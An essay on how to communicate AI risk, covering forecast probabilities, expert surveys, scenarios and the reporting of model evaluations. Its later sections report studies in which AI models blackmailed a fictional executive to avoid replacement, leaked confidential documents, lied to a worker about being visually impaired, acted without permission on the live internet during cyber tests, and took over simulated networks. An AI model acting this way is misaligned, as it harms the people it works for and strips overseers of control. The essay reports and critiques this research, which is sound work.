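Estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI vary widely. According to Field, Yampolskiy puts it at 99 percent, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on any of these estimates.

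An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a huge asteroid impact because they have seen thousands of small ones and know from physics how the frequency of impacts falls as size increases, but no comparable theory exists for AI.

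The philosopher Joe Carlsmith came about as close as anyone to deriving a number. In 2021 he divided the danger into six steps, beginning with whether people will be able to build AI systems that plan and act strategically by 2070. The last step was whether a permanent loss of human control would amount to an existential catastrophe. He gave each step a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied:

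0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

When a risk estimate is split into steps, readers can see which step they dispute and put in their own figure, which they can't do with a single total of 5 percent. But the inputs are one person's judgments, and the result is very sensitive to them. Six steps at 90 percent each give 53 percent, and six at 60 percent give about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised his total to more than 10 percent. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates argues that averages mislead when uncertainty about such steps covers several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate is about 1.6 percent, but Bates prefers to say that the risk is more likely than not below 3 percent.

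Without past cases or a theory, a forecaster can only offer judgment. In the 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the middle half of the AI specialists put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at between 0.25 and 12 percent. Three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1 percent or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor show why people can't rely on a forecaster's track record, as they often do, to judge forecasts of very small probabilities. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event never happens, a forecast of 1 percent gets a penalty of 0.0001, and a forecast of one in a million gets practically none. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know every true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1 percent. By their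 calculation, it would take around a trillion forecasts to show which of the two is better. Under other scoring rules, the penalty for giving zero to something that then happens is unlimited, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to choose the high end of his range.

Defenders of numerical risk estimates reply that refusing to give one only hides a judgment, since a government that leaves AI development alone is acting as if the risk is low enough to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk, and a reader commenting on the essay asked how they could know that if the risk is so hard to estimate. The objection is fair, because "likely to increase" is a claim about probability. Their partial answer is that people who want to restrict others' freedom should have to justify their numbers. But that rule only determines who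 has to make the case, without establishing how large the risk is.

Another commenter raised a difficulty for both sides: "if nobody does anything" has a clear meaning for an asteroid but not for AI. AI companies build the hazard, but they also work to make it controllable because customers want products that follow instructions. An estimate of 5 percent could therefore mean 5 percent despite enormous safety efforts, or 5 percent if safety efforts stay at their current level. A speaker who quotes the figure should say which the forecaster meant, if the forecaster specified it.

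The other common reply is that people can score forecasters on nearer questions. Narayanan and Kapoor agree when the questions are about milestones, such as results on particular tests or effects on the economy. It is harder to draw conclusions about extinction from those scores. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, worried experts and skeptics expected the answer to one of the best questions they found, due by 2030, to close only about 5 percent of the gap between them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but researchers don't yet know how far that skill carries over to unusual ones.

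Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody has measured these probabilities, and a speaker shouldn't present them as measurements. They are still useful for showing what a particular person believes, provided the speaker also gives that person's name and reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves ask forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and praise the tournament for doing so.

### How earlier AI forecasts fared

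Experts have often expected too much of AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years, but hospitals are still hiring radiologists.

Recent mistakes have mostly been underestimates of AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Four were about how well AI would do in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. On average, the AI specialists had given a probability of 24.6 percent to the results that AI systems went on to achieve, and the superforecasters had given 9.7 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone using the tournament's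 extinction estimates to prefer those of the superforecasters, but the specialists were less wrong on these four questions.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply timid about technology. The specialists expected machines to be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Speakers therefore have good reason to show the trend itself, as long as they say that extending it is an assumption.

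In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the 18 months up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts had expected somewhat slower progress. Company leaders had been a little too optimistic, as what they expected in six months took between six and 18. Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so the conclusion favors his earlier view, but he says his own forecasts were also too slow.

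The biggest surprise came in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports forecasts by 339 specialists from industry, universities and policy. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the one on the equations of fluid flow. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's model Claude.

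An event happening doesn't disprove a forecast that gave it a 60 percent chance. The date is harder to reconcile with the panel's forecast, because 60 percent spread evenly over 15 years gives only 4 percent for the first year. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 also had the order of events wrong. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, according to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

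Whether a forecast failed can also depend on the exact terms of the question. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky complains that a week earlier forecasters had still expected the proof in 2035. The median date on the public forecasting site Metaculus, in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), was December 2035. But only 17 people had answered, and the question requires that an AI work independently and that the proof appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge guided Claude's approach and released the proof as computer code, so it might not count.

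None of this shows that extinction is likely. Faster progress makes the early steps of an argument like Carlsmith's more probable, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people will be able to control what they build.

### Words, numbers and ranges

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the report, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

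The United Nations climate panel tried to prevent misreadings of its probability terms by defining them. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability of at least 90 percent and "very unlikely" means 10 percent or less. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues showed 223 people sentences from one of the reports, and in 2014 they published a similar study covering 24 countries. Readers typically placed both terms closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. They came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numbers beside the words. Someone who thinks an AI disaster is "very unlikely" should therefore add the number she has in mind, such as "less than 10 percent".

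Speakers sometimes leave out ranges because they fear looking unsure. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read a figure, such as the unemployment rate, alone, with a numeric range, or with a verbal warning that the true figure could be higher or lower. The range made people see the figure as less certain but only slightly reduced their trust in the figure or its source. The verbal warning reduced trust more than the range did.

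These experiments concerned measured facts with fairly narrow ranges. The AI specialists' range of 0.25 to 12 percent is much wider, with a top 48 times its bottom, and it shows how far people disagree rather than how precisely something was measured. Disagreement seems to do more damage. In 2020 Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on uncertainty in science communication and found that stated ranges and probabilities usually had neutral or positive effects, while conflict among experts usually had negative ones. A speaker who presents the specialists' range as a margin of error might keep more trust, but she would be misleading her audience about what it is.

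People's estimates of very small probabilities can also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower when the question included example odds of rare events. A poll on the chance of extinction may therefore measure the effect of the question's format as much as people's beliefs. People also disagree about which probabilities count as large. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent.

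Even professionals can describe their own numbers wrongly. The expert panel that forecast the Millennium Prize also estimated what share of its members would say in 2030 that events best matched a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average estimate was 23 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute first published this as the probability of the scenario. It changed the wording after a reader objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

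### Why "97 percent of experts agree" has no counterpart for AI

Consensus messages are popular in climate communication because many people don't know how far scientists agree, and the messages do correct this. In 2022 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines. Consensus messages had an effect size of 0.55 on how much people thought scientists agreed, but only 0.12 on what people believed about the science. A study in 27 countries, published in 2024, found the same pattern for climate change. People became slightly more convinced and worried, but no more supportive of public action.

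A message about expert consensus needs a clear claim, a high level of agreement, and an accepted idea of who the experts are. The claim that humans are warming the planet has all three. For "AI may cause extinction", there is neither enough agreement nor an accepted set of experts. Field asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The average was 1.57 among safety researchers and 3.57 among people in industry. The safety researchers were a small group, but with a gap that wide, the result depends largely on who is counted as an expert.

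The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement is not a consensus message in this sense. Hundreds of well-informed people signed it, which is real evidence, but nobody knows what share of their colleagues would have refused. A speaker who wants to cite agreement can choose a claim that most researchers support. Grace and colleagues found that 70 percent of AI researchers wanted society to prioritize safety research more than it did, and that 86 percent thought the use of AI to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

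### What AI researchers expect

In October 2023, 2,778 AI researchers answered a survey by Grace and colleagues, the latest large survey to ask such researchers for probabilities. All of them estimated how good or bad the long-run result would be if machines came to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Each also received one of three questions about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power.

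| What researchers estimated | Median | Mean | Gave 10 percent or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run result, such as extinction, if such machines exist | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or permanent loss of power | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| The same, because humans cannot control AI | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| The same as the second row, within 100 years | 5% | 14% | 41% |

The mean is always higher because a few large answers pull it up. Five people who say 0.1, 1, 5, 15 and 60 percent have a median of 5 and a mean of about 16, as in the second row. A speaker can therefore truthfully alarm an audience by saying that the average AI researcher sees a 16 percent chance of catastrophe, or calm it by saying that the typical one sees a 5 percent chance or that more than half put it below 10. The same survey found that 68 percent thought good results more likely than bad ones.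 The spread is the most informative part because it shows that researchers don't agree on either 5 or 16 percent.

The median in the third row is twice the one in the second, although extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction caused by AI in any way. Different people answered the two questions, and mentioning a cause may have made the event easier to imagine. Wording affected dates even more. Researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047, but the same chance for every occupation only by 2116, although the two are nearly the same thing.

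Critics object to asking such questions at all. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined to take part because many of the questions seemed to him to assume an existential threat. About 15 percent of those invited answered. Grace and colleagues kept the invitation vague and paid people $50 to avoid getting replies only from those who were worried. Only a tenth of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of machines smarter than people. It is therefore unlikely that large numbers of committed activists replied, but most of the estimates came from people who had not studied the question closely.

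In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, rather than to estimate probabilities. Malicious use came first with 11 percent, and only 3 percent named existential risk. They treat this as a corrective to public debate, and it is a useful one for anybody who thinks the field is preoccupied with extinction. But it doesn't show that the other 97 percent think the risk is negligible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

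### What a scenario adds

A percentage contains no information about how a catastrophe would happen, which is often what people most want to know. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published "AI 2027" with Scott Alexander and three others. It describes, month by month, how a fictional company automates its own research, finds signs that its AI is deceiving it, and has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending the AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other the company slows down in time and humanity survives.

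The scenario reached people who don't usually read technical reports. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it. Because it laid out events in order, readers who found it absurd could say where it went wrong, and everyone could later compare it with the news. However, no experiment has tested whether it made readers' beliefs more accurate, and there is a good reason to worry that it didn't.

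Every added detail makes a story less probable, because more things have to happen. If each of ten steps has an 80 percent chance, the chance of all ten happening is about 11 percent. But details also make a story easier to picture, and people mistake that for likelihood. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an example from two groups of professional forecasters. One group judged the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Their estimates were higher than those the other group gave for a break for any reason.

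The general danger from AI can be more probable than any one story about how it could cause harm, if many other stories lead to the same outcome. The same point applies to Shermer's objection to doomsday scenarios. A writer who tells such a story has to say this and estimate the general danger separately. Otherwise readers may believe the details too readily, or reject the whole idea when one detail turns out wrong.

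The title "AI 2027" caused the most trouble. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches people in all areas was 2028, and most of his co-authors expected it later. By the end of 2025 he had moved to about 2030. The Guardian reported this in January 2026 under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The authors complained that press reports had misrepresented both the old forecast and the new one. They had a point, but the title makes it easy to mistake 2027 for the forecast.

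In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, moved sharply the other way, toward earlier dates. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed it down. All of its authors shared this view, though until then even the one with the earliest date had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Others were not persuaded. In a debate later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation.

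Good forecasters should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes, as Bayes' rule requires. But someone who has seen only the headlines has watched the same people go from 2027 to 2030 and back to 2027, and could reasonably wonder whether they know anything. Giving the reason along with the new date helps. In November the main reason was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one leading company, which gives outsiders something to argue about that a median alone does not.

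### Four ways to state one forecast

The first row of the table above is a good test of the different formats, because it comes with a condition that is easy to lose. The shortest version is a bare percentage:

> There is a 5 percent chance that advanced AI will lead to a result as bad as human extinction.

People can remember this figure and compare it with other risks, but it sounds like a measurement. It leaves out who made the estimates, how widely the estimates differed, and the condition that machines first come to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

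A frequency version might read:

> Imagine 100 worlds like ours. In 5 of them, advanced AI leads to a result as bad as human extinction.

Many people find counts easier to understand than percentages, but counts can also be more frightening. In an experiment that Paul Slovic and colleagues published in 2000, clinicians had to decide whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. Of those told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit violence, 41 percent refused, compared with 21 percent of those told that such patients had a 20 percent chance of doing so. Counts pose a deeper problem for AI risk. Unlike 100 similar patients, 100 worlds could never be observed, so stating the risk as a number of worlds out of 100 suggests a past record that the forecast lacks.

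An "if, then" version restores the condition:

> If machines come to do every task better and more cheaply than people, there is a 5 percent chance that the long-run result will be as bad as human extinction.

A skeptic can accept this sentence while doubting that such machines will ever exist. If the conversation turns to that doubt, the speaker should say how likely the "if" is. The same researchers gave it even odds by 2047. Using this format for policy is riskier, because a conditional forecast doesn't show what causes what, as Astral Codex Ten warns. Forecasters might expect more disasters in cases where governments ban advanced AI, but only because governments are more likely to ban it after something has gone badly wrong.

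The last version gives the range and its source:

In October 2023, researchers at AI Impacts and several universities asked AI specialists how likely a result as bad as human extinction would be if machines one day did every task better and more cheaply than people. About four in ten put the chance below 5 percent, and about as many put it at 10 percent or more. Roughly one in seven of the people invited replied.

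This version is the most accurate of the four and the hardest to use. It has no single number to remember, and the research on expert conflict suggests that it will reduce trust somewhat. It is also the only version that shows listeners that the forecast is a collection of opinions, now three years old. It suits a briefing for officials, who can ask about the sample. Someone giving a speech could shorten it to "AI researchers disagree about whether this could end in extinction, but in 2023 more than a third of them put the chance at 10 percent or higher", and keep the rest for questions.

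## How should test results be described to people who cannot check them?

Model evaluations are now the most quoted evidence of AI risk. They look firmer than forecasts because somebody ran a real system and recorded what it did. But the tester saw the system in one setting and the audience wants to know how it would behave in another, so the speaker has to explain how different the two settings are.

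### From a test to a claim about the world

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could take over a simulated company network called The Last Ones. AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to do this. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. A speaker could truthfully say either that an AI had taken over a company network from start to finish or that it had failed seven times out of ten.

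Neither statement is about real networks. To make a claim about real networks, a speaker has to know what the testers set up, what the system did and how often, and then assume that whatever mattered in the test also holds in use. In this test, AISI told the model to attack a small, weakly defended network. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and National Cyber Security Centre warned in *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) that a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean that a model will find and fix real vulnerabilities.

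What a result shows also depends on the kind of test. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. The network test measured capability, so telling the model to attack was not a flaw. A single success is enough to show that a system can do something. A propensity test has to leave the system a real choice, and one bad outcome means little unless the tester also reports how often it happened, both in the test and when the system had no reason to misbehave.

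### The blackmail study

In June 2025 Anthropic published a propensity test of 16 models from several companies. Each model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In some versions, other emails showed that colleagues had already failed to talk him out of replacing it. The researchers counted how often the model threatened to expose the affair.

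The best-known figures cover five of the models. Nolan (2025) reported in the Fortune article *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of runs. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate of the five, at 79 percent.

Anthropic argued that finding the same pattern in so many developers' models suggested a general risk rather than one company's mistake. The researchers cautioned that they had deliberately forced the models to choose between failure and harm, that real workplaces usually offer other options, and that they had seen no evidence of such behavior in real use.

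An earlier version of the test had made news in May. Fortune (2025) called it "fictional and highly contrived" and mentioned that the testers had prompted the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions. The headline of Nolan's June article led with the highest rate and mentioned the threat to the models, but left out the invented company and the lack of alternatives. The article itself included both conditions and quoted the researchers' caveats at length.

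Other headlines also left out that the events were simulated. Salib (2025), a law professor, took the title *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* from a more extreme scenario, in which a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die. Anthropic called that setup "extremely contrived". Salib mentioned simulations in the subtitle but not in the title. NDTV's *Why Did Claude AI Try To Blackmail An Executive?* explained only below the headline that the executive was fictional.

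Reading the full article may not completely correct the impression left by a misleading headline. In experiments that Ullrich Ecker and colleagues published in 2014, headlines affected what people remembered and concluded even after they had read the article.

The headlines also left out Anthropic's comparison runs, in which nobody was about to replace the model. Salib reports that no model resorted to blackmail in those runs. The blackmail therefore depended on the threat of replacement, which gives readers more reason to take the 96 percent seriously.

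A summary can also mislead by saying that every model misbehaved. In another scenario, a competitor asked for confidential plans that would advance the model's assigned goal. All 16 models leaked documents at least once, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so in 4 percent of runs and several others in 99 or 100 percent.

Results like these also go out of date. According to NDTV, Anthropic has since made fixes to stop the blackmail. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company's view that the behavior originally came from internet text portraying AI as evil and eager to preserve itself. Anyone who cites the 96 percent figure now should say that it describes models from 2025.

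### The comparison with ape language

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they were teaching apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly cueing him. One of Nim's "sentences", 16 signs long, just repeated a demand for an orange. Funders withdrew their support after Terrace published his findings.

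Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, think that research on AI "scheming" is repeating these mistakes. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the people in charge don't share. They object that much of the evidence is anecdotal, that many studies lack a hypothesis or a comparison condition, and that researchers haven't agreed on what would count as scheming. They also object to describing models as if they had beliefs and desires. They say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

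The best-known anecdote that Summerfield and colleagues discuss comes from OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's tests and risks. The model had supposedly hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and had falsely told him it was visually impaired. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher, not the model, suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing.

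The historian Yuval Noah Harari told the story on American television without those details, but Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) notes that the system card had left them out too. People who retell a result can't restore a condition that its publisher never mentioned. Quanta's article was meant to debunk the story, but the magazine later had to correct its account of how humans had guided the model.

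A study can also use the wrong comparison condition. In one study, researchers told some models to answer dangerous questions incorrectly, and the models did. Summerfield and colleagues say this may show only that models follow instructions. They suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless cover story. For example, a model told to recommend one dessert might sometimes recommend another after learning that it is better. Nobody would call that a threat to humanity, but the test would have the same structure as some experiments on resisting shutdown.

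They make the same objection to the blackmail study. The scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure, so nobody knows whether the model would resort to blackmail in a less contrived scenario. They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being one.

Critics had complained that in earlier experiments researchers told models to pursue a goal at all costs. Salib's essay contains the best answer to this. In the blackmail study, researchers never gave that instruction, and in some versions they gave the model no explicit goal at all, so it is hard to argue that the models were merely following orders. The study also included comparison runs without the threat, which answer the complaint about missing controls. The models may still have been completing a story with an obvious ending, and the comparison runs can't rule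 that out, because removing the threat also removed the story.

Salib is less convincing when he says that similar situations arise frequently in the real world. Companies often replace models, but the model rarely has both compromising information about the person responsible and no other way to object. He also notes that models misbehaved less when they suspected a test, and infers that they might behave worse in real use. That is possible, but the researchers did not assign suspicion at random, so the runs in which a model became suspicious may have differed in other ways.

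Whether the model was role-playing also matters less than it seems. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, told Quanta Magazine that AI has no instinct for self-preservation, but that a role-playing system with access to someone's bank account could still do catastrophic damage.

Researchers can also answer the critique with evidence from outside the laboratory. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched more than 183,000 transcripts of AI conversations that people had posted on X. They counted 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 that involved scheming or related behavior, such as ignoring direct instructions or lying to users. None was catastrophic. The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. This is good evidence that such behavior happens without a researcher provoking it, but it doesn't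 show how common the behavior is, because people post what surprises them. Some of the rise may also reflect more people using AI agents.

In the summer of 2026, AISI was running seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent acted without permission on the live internet against real people and organizations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. AISI also published some of the instructions it had given the agents. From these, the security expert Bruce Schneier concluded that the agents had gone well beyond the assignment but had not broken any explicit prohibition, as Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports. Saying that an AI exceeded its task is very different from saying that it defied its orders, and outsiders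 could tell which was true only because AISI had published the wording.

### Does human-like wording mislead people?

Many critics share the worry of Summerfield and colleagues about human-like language. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such language changes what readers think. They recruited Americans through Prolific and analyzed 815 responses after excluding people who did poorly on a reading test. Of these respondents, 718 read a packet of seven or eight pages about either chatbot-style language models or recommendation systems such as Netflix's. Half of the packets used human-like wording and half described the same content in neutral wording. The human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral version said that nobody understands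 "the mechanisms behind them".

Before and after reading, participants ranked who was responsible when AI caused harm. They also answered questions about losing control of AI, AI replacing human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good or bad for society. Hou and colleagues analyzed 13 measures. When they combined the results for the two technologies, they found evidence on 12 measures that the wording made little or no difference, and the result on the other was inconclusive.

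The other 97 of the 815 participants read unedited articles about severe dangers from AI. Their view of AI's effect on society became clearly more negative, and they lost confidence in safety testing. Surprisingly, their views on losing control of AI did not clearly change. The evidence on safety testing is weaker than the evidence on society because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after, and the second set may have drawn more doubtful answers whatever participants had read. They asked the question about society in the same words both times, though participants may still have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

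People in the alarming group also used more human-like language when they described a chatbot conversation afterwards. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but they calculated that the data were only 2.7 times as likely with a real change as without one.

The content of a message probably matters more than whether its verbs sound human, at least right after one reading. But the packets explained how AI systems work rather than reporting test results, and no question asked what readers thought a model wanted. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether "the model schemed" misleads people about a test result. The safest course is to use ordinary verbs for what a model did and avoid verbs that imply a motive. For example, a communicator can write that "the model sent a threatening email," which anyone with the log can check, without adding the theory that it did so because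 it "wanted to survive."

### A simulated company network

On December 1, 2026, AISI reported on a harder network, called Zero Energy, that had taken five months to build. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of it without human help in all 23 runs that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists all the test conditions. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Automated protection software was running, but no person or AI was responding to attacks. An error in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation.

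Other articles mentioned fewer of these conditions. Examples are News' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

| Report | Safeguards off | No active defenders | Setup error | Time given for GPT-6.2 Astra |
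|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Median run, 15.4 hours |
| A News | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fastest run, 5.3 hours |
| The Jakarta Post | Yes | Yes | No | Fastest run |
| Engadget | Yes | No | No | Fastest in the headline, both in the text |

In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur explained the setup error well but called the network "weakly defended", which was how AISI had described the network it used in April.

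A two-sentence summary has room for the three main conditions:

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run that finished. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into.

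This version drops them:

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run that finished. The network had strong security and no planted way in, and the fastest attack took just over five hours.

The second summary is entirely true, but a business owner who reads it could easily conclude that anyone with an OpenAI account can take over her network in an afternoon. She can see from the first summary that an attacker would also have to get around the safeguards, find a way inside and avoid being noticed.

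Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting a model to cooperate, then a 40 percent chance of getting inside a given company, then a 30 percent chance of going unnoticed for long enough. Even if the model always succeeds from there, the chance of taking over that company is:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.06

A test result of 100 percent can be consistent with a 6 percent chance of taking over a real company. Even a 6 percent chance is not very reassuring, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost only $168. At that price, an attacker could try 100 companies for about $17,000 and expect to take over six.

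The 100 percent success rate is less certain than it sounds. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but a model that succeeds only 80 percent of the time would have about a 7 percent chance of doing the same. "Twelve out of twelve" is a better description than "always" because readers can see how many runs there were.

A speaker who lists the conditions that make the result less alarming should also list those that make it more alarming. The Jakarta Post quotes AISI as calling the findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. The Centre also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. Switching off the safeguards is a sensible way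 to find out what a criminal who got around them could do.

### What a fair summary must state

Research on how people read AI documentation helps more with designing it than with measuring what readers misunderstand. In 2022 Anamaria Crisan and colleagues watched 30 people use "model cards", shorter relatives of system cards. They built an interactive version because the usual ones assume training in machine learning. Studies of health news offer better evidence on caveats. In 2014 Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 British university press releases with the resulting news stories. When a release about animal research exaggerated what the research meant for humans, 86 percent of news stories did too, compared with 10 percent when the release did not exaggerate. Lewis Bott and colleagues reported in 2019 that caveats in science stories made readers more cautious without making them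 less interested.

An AI simulation resembles an animal study in that the result may not carry over, so whoever first publishes it should put the main condition in the opening sentence, where journalists will find it. At a minimum, a fair summary should state:

- who ran the test, when, and on which model;
- what the testers told the model to do, and which safeguards or alternatives they removed;
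- what the model did, in how many attempts, and what happened in any comparison runs;
- which differences between the test and real use matter most, including any that make real use more dangerous.

For the blackmail study, that might read:

In 2025 Anthropic put AI models in charge of email at a fictional company. Each model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Five leading models, including Claude Opus 4, threatened to expose the affair in 79 to 96 percent of runs, but no model did so when nobody planned to replace it. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other options, so these rates don't measure how often this would happen in a real office.

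A headline has no room for all of that, but it can keep the most important condition: "In staged test with few other options, leading AI models usually chose blackmail."

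## Which harms and what tone should a message lead with?

People who summarize a test result accurately still have to choose which danger to mention first. Campaigners who worry about catastrophe have often opened with extinction. Since late 2025, though, extinction has ranked last in two large message tests, and some campaigners now advise opening with jobs, children or data centers.

### Eighteen messages in competition

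Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wrote 18 short messages about AI, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Over two days in October 2025, they tested the messages on 1,063 Americans recruited through online panels. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

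Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle. People picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst more often than as the best, and those about existential risk ranked last.

Forcing a choice has an advantage over asking for ratings, because many people rate everything highly. Each message also appeared about 3,500 times, so the order is probably not due to chance. But the scores can't show whether any message works. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the wins and losses cancel out across all 18 messages. Some messages therefore have to score above zero and others below it, whether all of them would move people to act or none would.

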